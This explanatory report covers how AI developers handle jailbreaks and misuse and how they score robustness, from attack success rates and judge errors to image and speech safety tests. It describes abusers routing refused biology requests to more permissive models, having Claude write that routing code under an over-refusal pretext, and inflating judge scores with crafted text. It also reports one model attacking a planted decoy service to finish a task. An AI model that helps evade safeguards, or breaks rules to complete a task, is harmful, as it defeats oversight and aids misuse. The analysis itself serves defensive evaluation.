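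How urgently Anthropic responds to a jailbreak depends on whether it is public, how many requests it works for, how far it degrades the model's answers, what the fix would cost, and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI has a rapid-response team on duty around the clock. Neither company publishes how long it takes to fix a jailbreak after it is reported.

In 2025, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days. By February 2026, it knew of no day when one had been available. But the jailbreaks it learned about privately took longer to fix than it had hoped, and it didn't say how long they took.

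Even at the predicted rate, an abuser could have a working technique on up to 73 days a year. Anthropic argues that someone who needs months of help can't rely on a technique that keeps disappearing. But an abuser could save up questions and ask them all on a day when the technique works. Anthropic concedes that a single session might be enough for a detailed plan, though it thinks sustained help would be much more useful.

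### Two cases that Anthropic caught

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed altering the chikungunya virus so that it would spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous, and the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute.

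Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies.

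The operator was back within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. He had Claude write much of the code that routed sensitive questions to more permissive models, describing the work as a way to reduce over-refusal. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude edited some of its written results.

In the second case, a researcher sent thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which have lighter safeguards. Anthropic estimates that these models gave only limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. By blocking this work on the stronger models, the classifiers had limited the harm well before anyone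 acted against the account.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in either case intended harm. The cases show that it can detect dangerous work and trace the people behind it, but not what share of such work it detects. It found the first case because a classifier blocked a request, and someone who never triggered a block might have left nothing to investigate. Anthropic expects skilled actors to make each request look harmless. It found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in this period, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. That could mean that the stronger safeguards worked or that abusers went unnoticed.

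### Where these measures stop working

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but nobody can read it later or compare it with earlier exchanges. The chikungunya platform used a service with such an agreement to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through partners with these agreements after the bans.

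OpenAI describes a related problem with its monitor for misaligned behaviour, a separate system that checks whether an AI agent is exceeding its instructions. Some API requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can't link them into a sequence or automatically pause the conversation. A misuse monitor that relied on linking requests would presumably have the same problem.

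Keeping more data would help, but a hospital or a law firm may want zero retention because its conversations are confidential. Identity checks require users to hand over personal information, and reviewing risky accounts means company staff may read the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. This is most likely to happen to virologists and security researchers, because their ordinary work resembles what the reviewers are looking for.

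More data at one company also wouldn't reveal a task that someone has split among several companies. Anthropic could see that the chikungunya platform was sending the refused questions elsewhere, but it couldn't tell from its own records what answers came back. Companies can share what they find, as Anthropic did, but usually only after the abuser has already had some help.

None of these measures applies to an open-weight model that someone runs on his own computer. He has no account to ban, the developer has no record of his questions, and a fix in the next version doesn't change the copy he already has. Anthropic worries about theft of its own weights for the same reason, since a thief could use the model without classifiers or pass it on to others. How well bans and identity checks protect against abuse therefore depends partly on how far the best open models lag behind the guarded ones,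 because a banned abuser loses little if he can download a model that is good enough for what he wants to do.

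## How is robustness turned into a number?

Developers estimate how well their defences work by attacking them and counting how many attacks succeed. The result is usually a percentage, which depends on both the model and the tester's choices: which requests to send, how to attack, how many attempts to allow, which version of the system to attack, and who judges the answers.

### Four ways to score the same assistant

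Suppose the publisher tests its reading assistant with 100 disguised requests for the murderer's name, each about a different novel. The assistant refuses 70, answers 25 by discussing the clues without spoiling the ending, and names the murderer in the other 5 cases. The attack success rate is 5%. The safe completion rate, the share of answers that stay within the rules, is 95%, because both refusals and harmless discussions count as safe.

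The publisher also sends 100 questions that the assistant should answer, such as what year a story is set in. The assistant refuses 8 of them, so its over-refusal rate is 8%.

The publisher then allows ten attempts at each novel instead of one. If the testers get the name at least once for 30 of the novels, the attack success rate over ten attempts is 30%, six times the rate with one attempt, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The worst-case success rate is 70%, the share of novels for which every attempt failed.

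### Choosing the requests and the system

A high attack success rate may only mean that the requests were harmless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 requests that an earlier study had used to compare jailbreaks. Each request was supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as failures to enforce that policy.

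A tester can also make a model look worse by choosing difficult requests. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations based on real use, around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Over-refusal rates also depend on the requests, since a model that never refuses a question about baking may still refuse many questions about vaccines.

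The tester also has to decide which system to attack. For example, OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards. The model's settings can also matter. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's models in 2025, Claude did better in one jailbreak scenario with reasoning off than with it on.

### From one attempt to fifty

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

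1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% failure rate per attempt and 50 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

A model that resists 98% of single attempts would thus give way to about 64% of attackers who try 50 times.

Researchers sometimes compare attacks without accounting for the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study picked the most promising of 392 answers to each request for its own method but generated only one for the rival. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

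Repeating an undisguised request many times can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. The study with the 160 requests sent each one once, undisguised, to a small Llama 2 model and reported 31% success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same undisguised requests 50 times each and got 83%, though they used a different judge and different sampling settings. The best jailbreak in the original study, which also had about 50 attempts per request, reached 88%.

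### Why real attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of making the model fail, regardless of earlier attempts, but some requests are more likely to succeed than others. An average failure rate of 2% could come from a model that fails 2% of the time on every request, or from one that always fails on 2 requests in 100 and never on the other 98. After 50 attempts at each request, the first model would probably have failed at least once on about 64% of them, and the second on only 2%.

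*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) covers the cases in between. It gives each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large n, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is then approximately

1 − C × n^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

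Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, so the share that succeed rises slowly with more attempts. With α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, the average chance of success is still 2% per attempt, but only about 22% of requests would succeed within 50 attempts and about 42% within 1,000. If every request had the same 2% chance, virtually all of them would succeed within 1,000.

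The average success rate for a single attempt therefore isn't enough to work out the risk from repeated attempts, so a developer has to try each request many times. When Chouldechova and colleagues changed a model's sampling settings, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% for most settings, but the success rate over 49 attempts changed greatly.

The attacker's chance of success also changes between attempts. It may rise as he reads each refusal and revises his request, and it falls if the developer restricts the attacker's account.

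Gray Swan tested how often prompt injection succeeds against Astra when an attacker can try repeatedly. It used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, these figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. The true single-attempt averages are probably higher, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others.

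OpenAI's internal test of the same kind of attack averages the results over single queries. In that test, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer, compared with about three times rarer in Gray Swan's test. Both results can be correct, because the tests used different attacks and counted results differently, but they give very different impressions of how much Astra had improved.

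### What zero failures can prove

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate per attempt, p, could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To support the claim that an attacker with 50 attempts has less than about a 5% chance of succeeding, a developer would need to show that p is at most 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

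Even 3,000 clean tests would not protect the developer from an attacker who adapts. The bound holds only if future attempts resemble the tests, and an attacker can choose ones that don't. If the publisher tested 3,000 requests that presented the question as proofreading, the result would not show how the model handles a reader who asks for a sequel in which the murderer is already in prison. Nasr and colleagues' tailored attacks on published defences exploited the same gap between tested and possible attacks.

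OpenAI gives a similar warning about a test of whether its models break rules to finish a difficult task. In 55.4% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a decoy service that the testers had planted, while Astra never did. OpenAI says this is limited evidence about other situations because the test covered only two decoy services.

### GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak scores

OpenAI's static test uses a fixed set of prompts that attacking models, including GPT-Red, wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table shows how often each model withheld unsafe help.

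| Subject of the attacks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

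The score for severe biology rose from 10.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 98.2% with Astra, and the score for cyber rose from 59.0% to 91.5%. OpenAI also quotes this comparison in *Path to Astra*. The gains are too large to be due to chance. For severe biology, the 95% confidence interval is 7.4% to 13.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.8% to 99.5% for Astra.

But the intervals don't account for how the prompts were chosen. Suppose two equally robust models, A and B, each fail on 10% of a large pool of attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If a tester collects the attacks that succeed against A and tries them on both models, A will resist none of them and B will resist about 90%. OpenAI's set is a milder case, since GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than half of the cyber prompts, but the selection still makes the older models look worse and exaggerates Astra's lead.

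Having a held-out attacker write half of the prompts guards against memorised attacks but doesn't remove the selection effect, because that attacker was also trying to beat earlier models. A fairer comparison would also include attacks designed to beat Astra and then tried on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Comparisons within the GPT-6 family should suffer less from this problem, because the prompts weren't aimed at any of its members. Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol in severe biology, 98.2% to 81.3%, is therefore probably more reliable than its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. In cyber, Astra leads Luna by only four points, the confidence intervals overlap, and some of Luna's score may come from refusing too much.

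The widths of the intervals suggest that each category has about 400 prompts or somewhat fewer. If so, Astra gave unsafe help on about seven of the severe biology prompts and about 30 of the cyber prompts. The static test doesn't measure whether an attacker could get unsafe help more often.

OpenAI's multi-turn test, which uses an adaptive automated attacker, comes closer to that question. OpenAI scores the answers by whether they could meaningfully help someone cause harm and plots the worst-case success rate against the number of attempts.

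Astra also did better than earlier models in this test. This is more convincing evidence of general improvement than the static result, because the attackers could adapt to Astra and OpenAI describes them as held out and quite different from those used in training. However, the attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, and the test again left out the production safeguards.

### When the judge is wrong

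People can't read every answer in tests of this size, so testers usually have another language model decide which answers are harmful. Such a judge makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. If α now stands for the true attack success rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags.

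Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally unsafe systems, each of which gives harmful answers 50% of the time. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each system, yet it reports a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if, for example, the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. Equal accuracy doesn't make the comparison fair unless the judge also makes the same kinds of mistake on both systems. That may not happen in practice, since an earlier study found that judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of answering safely for harmful help.

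False positives matter more as models become more robust. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 1% of its answers, and the judge flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. The reported rate will be

0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%

More than two-thirds of the reported successes are then mistakes by the judge. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the judge's mistakes were independent, a model that never failed would appear to fail on 64% of requests after 50 attempts at each.

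*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found errors of this kind in practice. Researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They used one automated judge to pick out answers that looked harmful, and human labellers then checked 6,642 of these. By the paper's count, the labellers considered only 1,437 harmful, or about 22%.

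The team then tested four other judges on a selection of the answers, half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. An attack that generates many slightly varied versions of a request benefited most from these errors. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the team corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

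The coin-flip result excludes answers that the first judge considered safe, most of which were plain refusals and easy to classify, so it doesn't mean that judges get half of all answers wrong. The judges were also specialised open models, some of them several years old, so the result can't be applied directly to the graders that OpenAI or Anthropic use. But the answers that look harmful determine an attack success rate, and the judges did badly on those.

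Adding more judges helped little. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several apparently successful answers for each request rather than stopping at the first, and correcting the reported rate for the judge's known errors. It also offers a smaller set of requests that are easier to judge. The judges' average accuracy rose to 70% on the 41 easiest, but a tester who uses only those doesn't learn how models handle the rest.

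An attacker can also manipulate the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that adding carefully chosen text to an answer could greatly inflate the judge's score. How easily this worked depended on the judging model and the wording of its instructions. A developer that trains an attacking model to earn high scores from a judge could therefore produce a model that is good at fooling the judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people did not find answers consistently more harmful as attacks were optimised further.

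### Answers that comply but don't help

A judge can correctly decide that a model has complied even though its answer is useless. Annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to help, even if its instructions would fail. That rule is reasonable for studying refusals, but when a request concerns weapons, the developer also needs to know whether the answer is correct.

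Checking real weapons instructions is dangerous and slow, so researchers use harmless questions with known answers. They ask the questions normally, then ask them again using a jailbreak, and compare the accuracy. If accuracy is a without the jailbreak and b with it, the relative loss is

(a − b) / a

The loss is measured relative to the starting score, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) used this approach on Llama 3.1 models and found losses of up to 91%. Jailbreaks that succeeded more often didn't reliably give more useful answers, and larger models didn't lose less than smaller ones.

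That last finding doesn't seem to hold for recent Claude models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty participants and expert red-teamers rather than academic papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7% on average and about 2% under the strongest attack.

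Many of the jailbreaks disguise the text, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at reading the disguises. This may be why Claude Opus 4 lost so much accuracy on disguised text in Cunningham and colleagues' earlier tests, while its successor loses little. The loss also depends on the kind of task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on an agentic task.

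These figures may somewhat overstate what an attacker gets. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, which it could identify because it had the answer key. Someone making a weapon usually can't tell which of ten answers is right. The questions were also multiple choice, and answering them is easier than working out a procedure and correcting it when it fails.

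Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. That seems right, because jailbreaks reduce capability least in the models that could help an abuser most. Because some capability can be lost, an attack's success rate needs to be reported with the share of the model's accuracy it preserves. An attack that works on 80% of requests but preserves 40% of the model's accuracy may be less useful to an abuser than one that works on 40% and preserves 95%.

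### When a test stops telling models apart

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. With 400 prompts, a model that fails on two and one that fails on five may differ only by chance. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks because its older tests had become relatively saturated, and it has dropped two prompt-injection tests for the same reason. Astra now scores 99.99% at resisting attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions.

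Such a score could mean that the model has become very robust or that the attacks in the test are no longer good enough to find its weaknesses, and the test alone can't show which. Developers therefore need to keep writing harder attacks, usually by looking for cases that current models get wrong. This brings back the selection effect, because each new test puts existing models at a disadvantage and makes the next model look like a bigger improvement than it is.

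Replacing tests also makes progress harder to track. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different system cards directly. To compare models over several years, a developer would have to rerun the old models on the new test, as OpenAI does for a few recent ones.

### Why developers' scores can't be ranked

Scores from different developers are even harder to compare. Suppose one company reports that attacks succeed 2% of the time and another reports 40%, but the first figure is for a single attempt and the second is the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds. If attempts on a given model are independent and equally likely to succeed, the second company's model is more robust. It fails on about 1% of attempts, while the first company's model would have a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50.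 The companies may also differ in what they forbid, how hard they attack, whether their filters are on, and how strict their judge is.

An outside group can remove some of these differences by giving every model the same test, as XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* did with five models of the GPT-5.2 generation. GPT-5.2 had the highest worst-case safety score, at 82%, while Doubao 1.8 scored 12% and Grok 4.1 Fast 4%. Fixed attack templates often failed, but attacks that built up over several turns were much more successful, so a test using only templates would have missed much of the weakness.

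The judge alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 82% versus 4%, but it can explain smaller ones. In its 2025 tests of Anthropic's models, OpenAI found that Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 overall. In one scenario, though, the two performed about equally well once OpenAI accounted for the automated judge's mistakes.

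## What do developers test and report for images, audio and video?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish much less about how their models handle dangerous pictures and recordings than about dangerous text. Most of what they publish concerns harmful help, where a user supplies a picture or speaks a request to try to get an answer that the developer forbids. Developers test separately for harmful media, where the picture or sound that the model produces is itself the harm, such as a fake nude of a real person or an imitation of somebody's voice.

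### How an image-plus-text test works

Each item in such a test needs a picture, a question and a rule for judging the answer. To test its reading assistant, the publisher could pair an illustration of a novel's main characters with the question "Which of them did it?" A judge then labels the answer safe or unsafe under the publisher's rule. The judge also needs the picture, because the answer "the woman on the left" gives away the ending only to someone who can see the illustration.

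A model can also score well because it misreads the image. If the assistant mistakes the illustration for one from a different novel, it reveals nothing, and the judge marks its answer as safe. To detect this, testers can type out the full request and check whether the assistant refuses it without the picture. They can also ask a harmless question about the same illustration to check whether the assistant can read it at all. This second control also catches an assistant that refuses whenever it receives a picture.

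In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes the image test as a set of disallowed requests that combine text and images, scored by the share of safe responses. The description doesn't mention controls, the number of items or whether the safeguards outside the model were on. OpenAI ran its main text benchmarks without those safeguards, so it may have done the same here.

### What the newest cards report

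The table draws on OpenAI's card for the GPT-6 family and its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) for voice models, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), and the summaries of recent Claude models that Anthropic (2026) publishes in its Transparency Hub. "Not stated" means the company's description of the test leaves out that detail.

| Model | Input | Test | Items | Result | Outside safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
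| GPT-6 Astra | Images with text | Disallowed requests | Not stated | Generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Images with text | Same test | Not stated | About the same as their GPT-5.6 versions | Not stated |
| GPT-Live-1 | Speech | Difficult prompts from real users, six categories | Not stated | 82% to 97% safe | Not stated |
| GPT-Live-1 | Speech | Synthetic prompts, eight categories | Not stated | 84% to 100% safe | Not stated |
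| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Images | Content-policy test | Not stated | No change from Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Audio and video | None in this card | | | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Computer control | Harmful computer tasks | 112 | 82.6% refused | Off |

Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts audio and video files, but its card gives no safety result for either. Google may report such results elsewhere. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists a separate card for the Gemini 3.8 Audio models, as well as newer cards for Gemini 4 Argon (updated October 13, 2026) and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (updated November 5).

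Claude models accept text and images. Anthropic counts voice dictation as text, which suggests that the model receives a transcript rather than audio.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is older than the rest. xAI trained that model on examples of correct refusals, reminds it of the safety policy through a fixed prompt and puts filters on the inputs to its API. Its summary of these measures doesn't specify whether the filters examine images.

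### An image test near its ceiling

OpenAI introduced its image test with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and its models already scored close to the maximum that year. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a third-party list of scores, shows the reasoning version of GPT-5 at 96.8% for hate, 98.8% for illicit content and 100% for attack planning. Even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored between 94.6% and 99.5% in the six categories.

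A test this close to its ceiling can miss large changes. GPT-6 Sol did about as well on images as GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was far better at resisting OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks. Some of that improvement was surely real, even allowing for how OpenAI chose the jailbreaks, but it hardly shows in the image results.

The image test may have been too easy to show the improvement, since GPT-5 had already scored close to the maximum and OpenAI describes the items as disallowed requests, not jailbreaks. That seems more likely than the improvement being confined to typed attacks. OpenAI may have changed the items since 2025. It wrote the harder Production Benchmarks after models saturated its text test, but the Astra card still uses the older test for images. OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved on that test, apart from a drop on hate that wasn't statistically significant.

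Google DeepMind publishes changes in safety scores between models instead of the scores themselves. The image safety result changed by 0.0 percentage points from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. That would be true whether both models had a violation rate of 1% or 30%, so it doesn't show how safe either one is. Older model cards don't help much. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a change of −0.33% from Gemini 3 Pro, a slight improvement, but Google keeps revising its tests and warns that results from different cards aren't directly comparable.

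In the same results, the multilingual safety score for Gemini 3.8 Flash got worse by 5.4 points, which Google calls a slight regression. Its staff checked the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This is reassuring about multilingual safety, but it makes the image result harder to interpret. If the automated judge makes that many mistakes, the change of zero for images might reflect its errors as much as the model's behaviour.

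### Claude at the computer

Anthropic gives Claude control of a computer in a closed-off environment and asks it to carry out 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale. With the safeguards outside the model turned off, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of the tasks, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each refused 79.5%, or all but about 23 tasks. Mythos 5.1 refused the most, at 87.5%.

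A model that operates a computer through its screen has to interpret screenshots, so these tasks may test whether Claude still refuses while it works with images. But Anthropic asks for the harmful task directly, so the test doesn't show whether Claude recognises a forbidden request that appears only in a photograph. Anthropic reports no test of that kind in its summaries of Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, though these include only some of what is in the longer system cards.

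Anthropic also reports prompt-injection results by type of task. The attacker in these tests is a third party, but the results give some indication of whether screens are a weak point. When Haiku 5.5 used a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 24.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when it used other tools and 0.2% when it wrote code. However, the tasks differ in more than their input, and in a second test the older Haiku 4.5 was more vulnerable when coding. An automated attacker trained against previous Claude models succeeded against it in 58% of attempts on coding tasks and 19% on computer use. Against Haiku 5.5, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeded on either.

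### Speech tests since GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, focused on conversations in which the model listened and spoke directly. OpenAI reused its existing text prompts and graders by converting the prompts to audio with text-to-speech software, playing them to the model and usually scoring a transcript of the reply.

According to *论文专题讲解:GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a Chinese-language commentary, converting text tests to speech can lose formulas, code and layout. A synthetic voice may also lack the accents, background noise, interruptions, emotion and overlapping speakers of real conversations. Human testers could test some of these conditions. More than 100 red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries or regions, tested successive versions of GPT-4o from March to June 2024. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the system card, OpenAI had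 not finished making the model robust to difficult audio when it published the card.

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1 as the default voice model for paying ChatGPT users. It can listen while it speaks, so users can interrupt it mid-sentence. OpenAI built two new speech tests for it. The first uses recordings that users had agreed to share and focuses on cases that the older Advanced Voice Mode handled badly. The second uses difficult prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted into speech. The table shows the share of safe responses.

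| Category | Real prompts, older model | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, older model | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 74% | 97% | 63% | 97% |
| Self-harm | 89% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 97% | 76% | 97% |
| Personal data | 96% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Mental health | 90% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
| Emotional reliance | 88% | 82% | 72% | 91% |
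| Hate | | | 87% | 100% |
| Gore | | | 61% | 97% |

Illicit behaviour is the category closest to high-stakes abuse. On the real prompts in that category, the failure rate fell from 26% for the older model to 3% for the newer one. This probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI chose the prompts based on the older model's weaknesses. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, which free users get, failed on 6%. An abuser who keeps opening new accounts would most likely use that version.

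On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 did 6 points worse than the older model on real prompts but 19 points better on synthetic ones. OpenAI explains that the synthetic prompts contain clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, with persistent users. A good score on synthetic speech may therefore not carry over to actual use.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but it says the drop on emotional reliance wasn't statistically significant, and this implies a rough upper limit. If the two models' results are treated as independent samples of n prompts each, a drop from 88% to 82% is significant at the usual 95% level when

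0.06 > 1.96 × √[(0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / n]

This is true once n is above about 270. The category therefore probably has at most a few hundred prompts, allowing for rounding in the published scores. That is enough to detect a large change between models, but far too few to measure a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations.

### Accents, noise and interruptions

Neither GPT-Live test isolates the effect of accent, language, noise or interruption. Recordings from real users presumably include all of these, but OpenAI publishes only one score per category. It also says it transcribes the recordings before generating the model's responses. If the model received the transcripts instead of the audio, the test would have removed the accents and noise that make real recordings useful. The model does receive audio in the synthetic test.

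OpenAI's red-teamers tried some of these conditions, including childlike voices and distorted audio, in several languages and with the safeguards outside the model turned off. They began before the model had any safety training and did two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed that its fixes worked, but it gives no success rates.

To measure the effect of an accent, a tester has to keep the request the same and change only the speaker, as *VoxSafeBench* did. Interruptions are harder to test because the result may depend on when the user interrupts. For example, the publisher's assistant might be discussing the clues safely when a reader interrupts to ask, "So it was the doctor?" Answering "yes" would then reveal the ending. A tester would need to try the same interruption at several points in the answer and judge the whole exchange.

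Google does report a separate result for languages, but the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't say whether its multilingual test includes speech.

### Public benchmarks

Outside researchers usually publish more detail about what their tests contain. MM-SafetyBench, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues released in 2023, has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question comes with three pictures, for a total of 5,040 question-picture pairs. One picture illustrates the question's key phrase, another shows the phrase as written text, and the third does both. The question refers to the picture instead of stating the phrase.

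Even a near-perfect score on MM-SafetyBench would be weak evidence that a current model resists high-stakes abuse. Only 44 of the benchmark's questions concern malware, and no scenario is specifically about biological or chemical weapons. About a third of the questions ask for legal, financial or health advice or concern government decisions, and answering these is often harmless. The questions have also been public for about three years, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not.

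Newer benchmarks cover the types of input that MM-SafetyBench leaves out. Video-SafetyBench uses videos, VoxSafeBench uses speech, and Omni-SafetyBench and Omni-UBench combine several types. Like any fixed set of test items, they don't test a model against attackers who adapt.

Leading commercial models have nearly saturated the easiest items, such as the plain harmful requests that *MUSE* presented in different forms. They still have plenty of room to improve on harder items, such as the spoken requests for credentials in *VoxSafeBench*. A benchmark's overall average can therefore look saturated when its harder items are not.

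### When the picture or the voice is the harm

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, from April 2026, describes classifiers that block forbidden requests before they reach the image generator. A multimodal model trained to reason about content policies then checks the text and images going into the generator and the image that comes out.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, from September, describes checking the uploaded picture and the prompt together for malicious edits. A photo of a colleague at the beach and a request to change her clothes can each be innocent, but together they may be an attempt to make a sexual image of her. OpenAI also prohibits some imagery of real people, places and events, and checks both the prompt and the image for it.

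To prevent impersonation, OpenAI limited GPT-4o to approved voices and had a classifier check the audio as the model produced it. ConductAtlas reports that GPT-4o refused to identify speakers by their voices in about 98% of the cases where it should have. GPT-4o's protections against erotic and violent speech didn't cover sound effects or wordless vocal sounds. OpenAI's red-teamers found that the GPT-Live models complied with the policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, so OpenAI concentrated on other risks.

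Video generators combine the problems of images and audio. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that takes text, images, audio and video and produces video. A user could supply a person's face in one file and their voice in another, so developers have to check the files together.

### Do the tests reach weapons and cyberattacks?

Published tests of harmful help through images and speech mostly cover only general categories of content. The 2025 version of OpenAI's image test covered hate, extremism, illicit content, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. Attack planning includes planned violence, and illicit content might include some questions about weapons, but OpenAI gives no separate image score for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. Google's image result covers its general content policies. Anthropic tests Claude's coding agent on 61 cyber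 requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as writing malware. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of them, but the test description doesn't mention images.

For speech, OpenAI relies largely on GPT-Live passing complex work to a stronger model, whose own safeguards then apply. OpenAI judged that without this delegation, neither version of GPT-Live could plausibly count as High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and neither can run code. The company also monitors calls for biological and chemical danger. It can interrupt or end a call, or degrade the service after repeated abuse.

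This is a sensible arrangement, but it depends on what GPT-Live passes to the stronger model. If GPT-Live shortened a long conversation to a single question, it might leave out an earlier remark that revealed the user's intent. OpenAI ran its speech tests with delegation on, which could expose such problems, but the categories it reports don't include biology or cyber.

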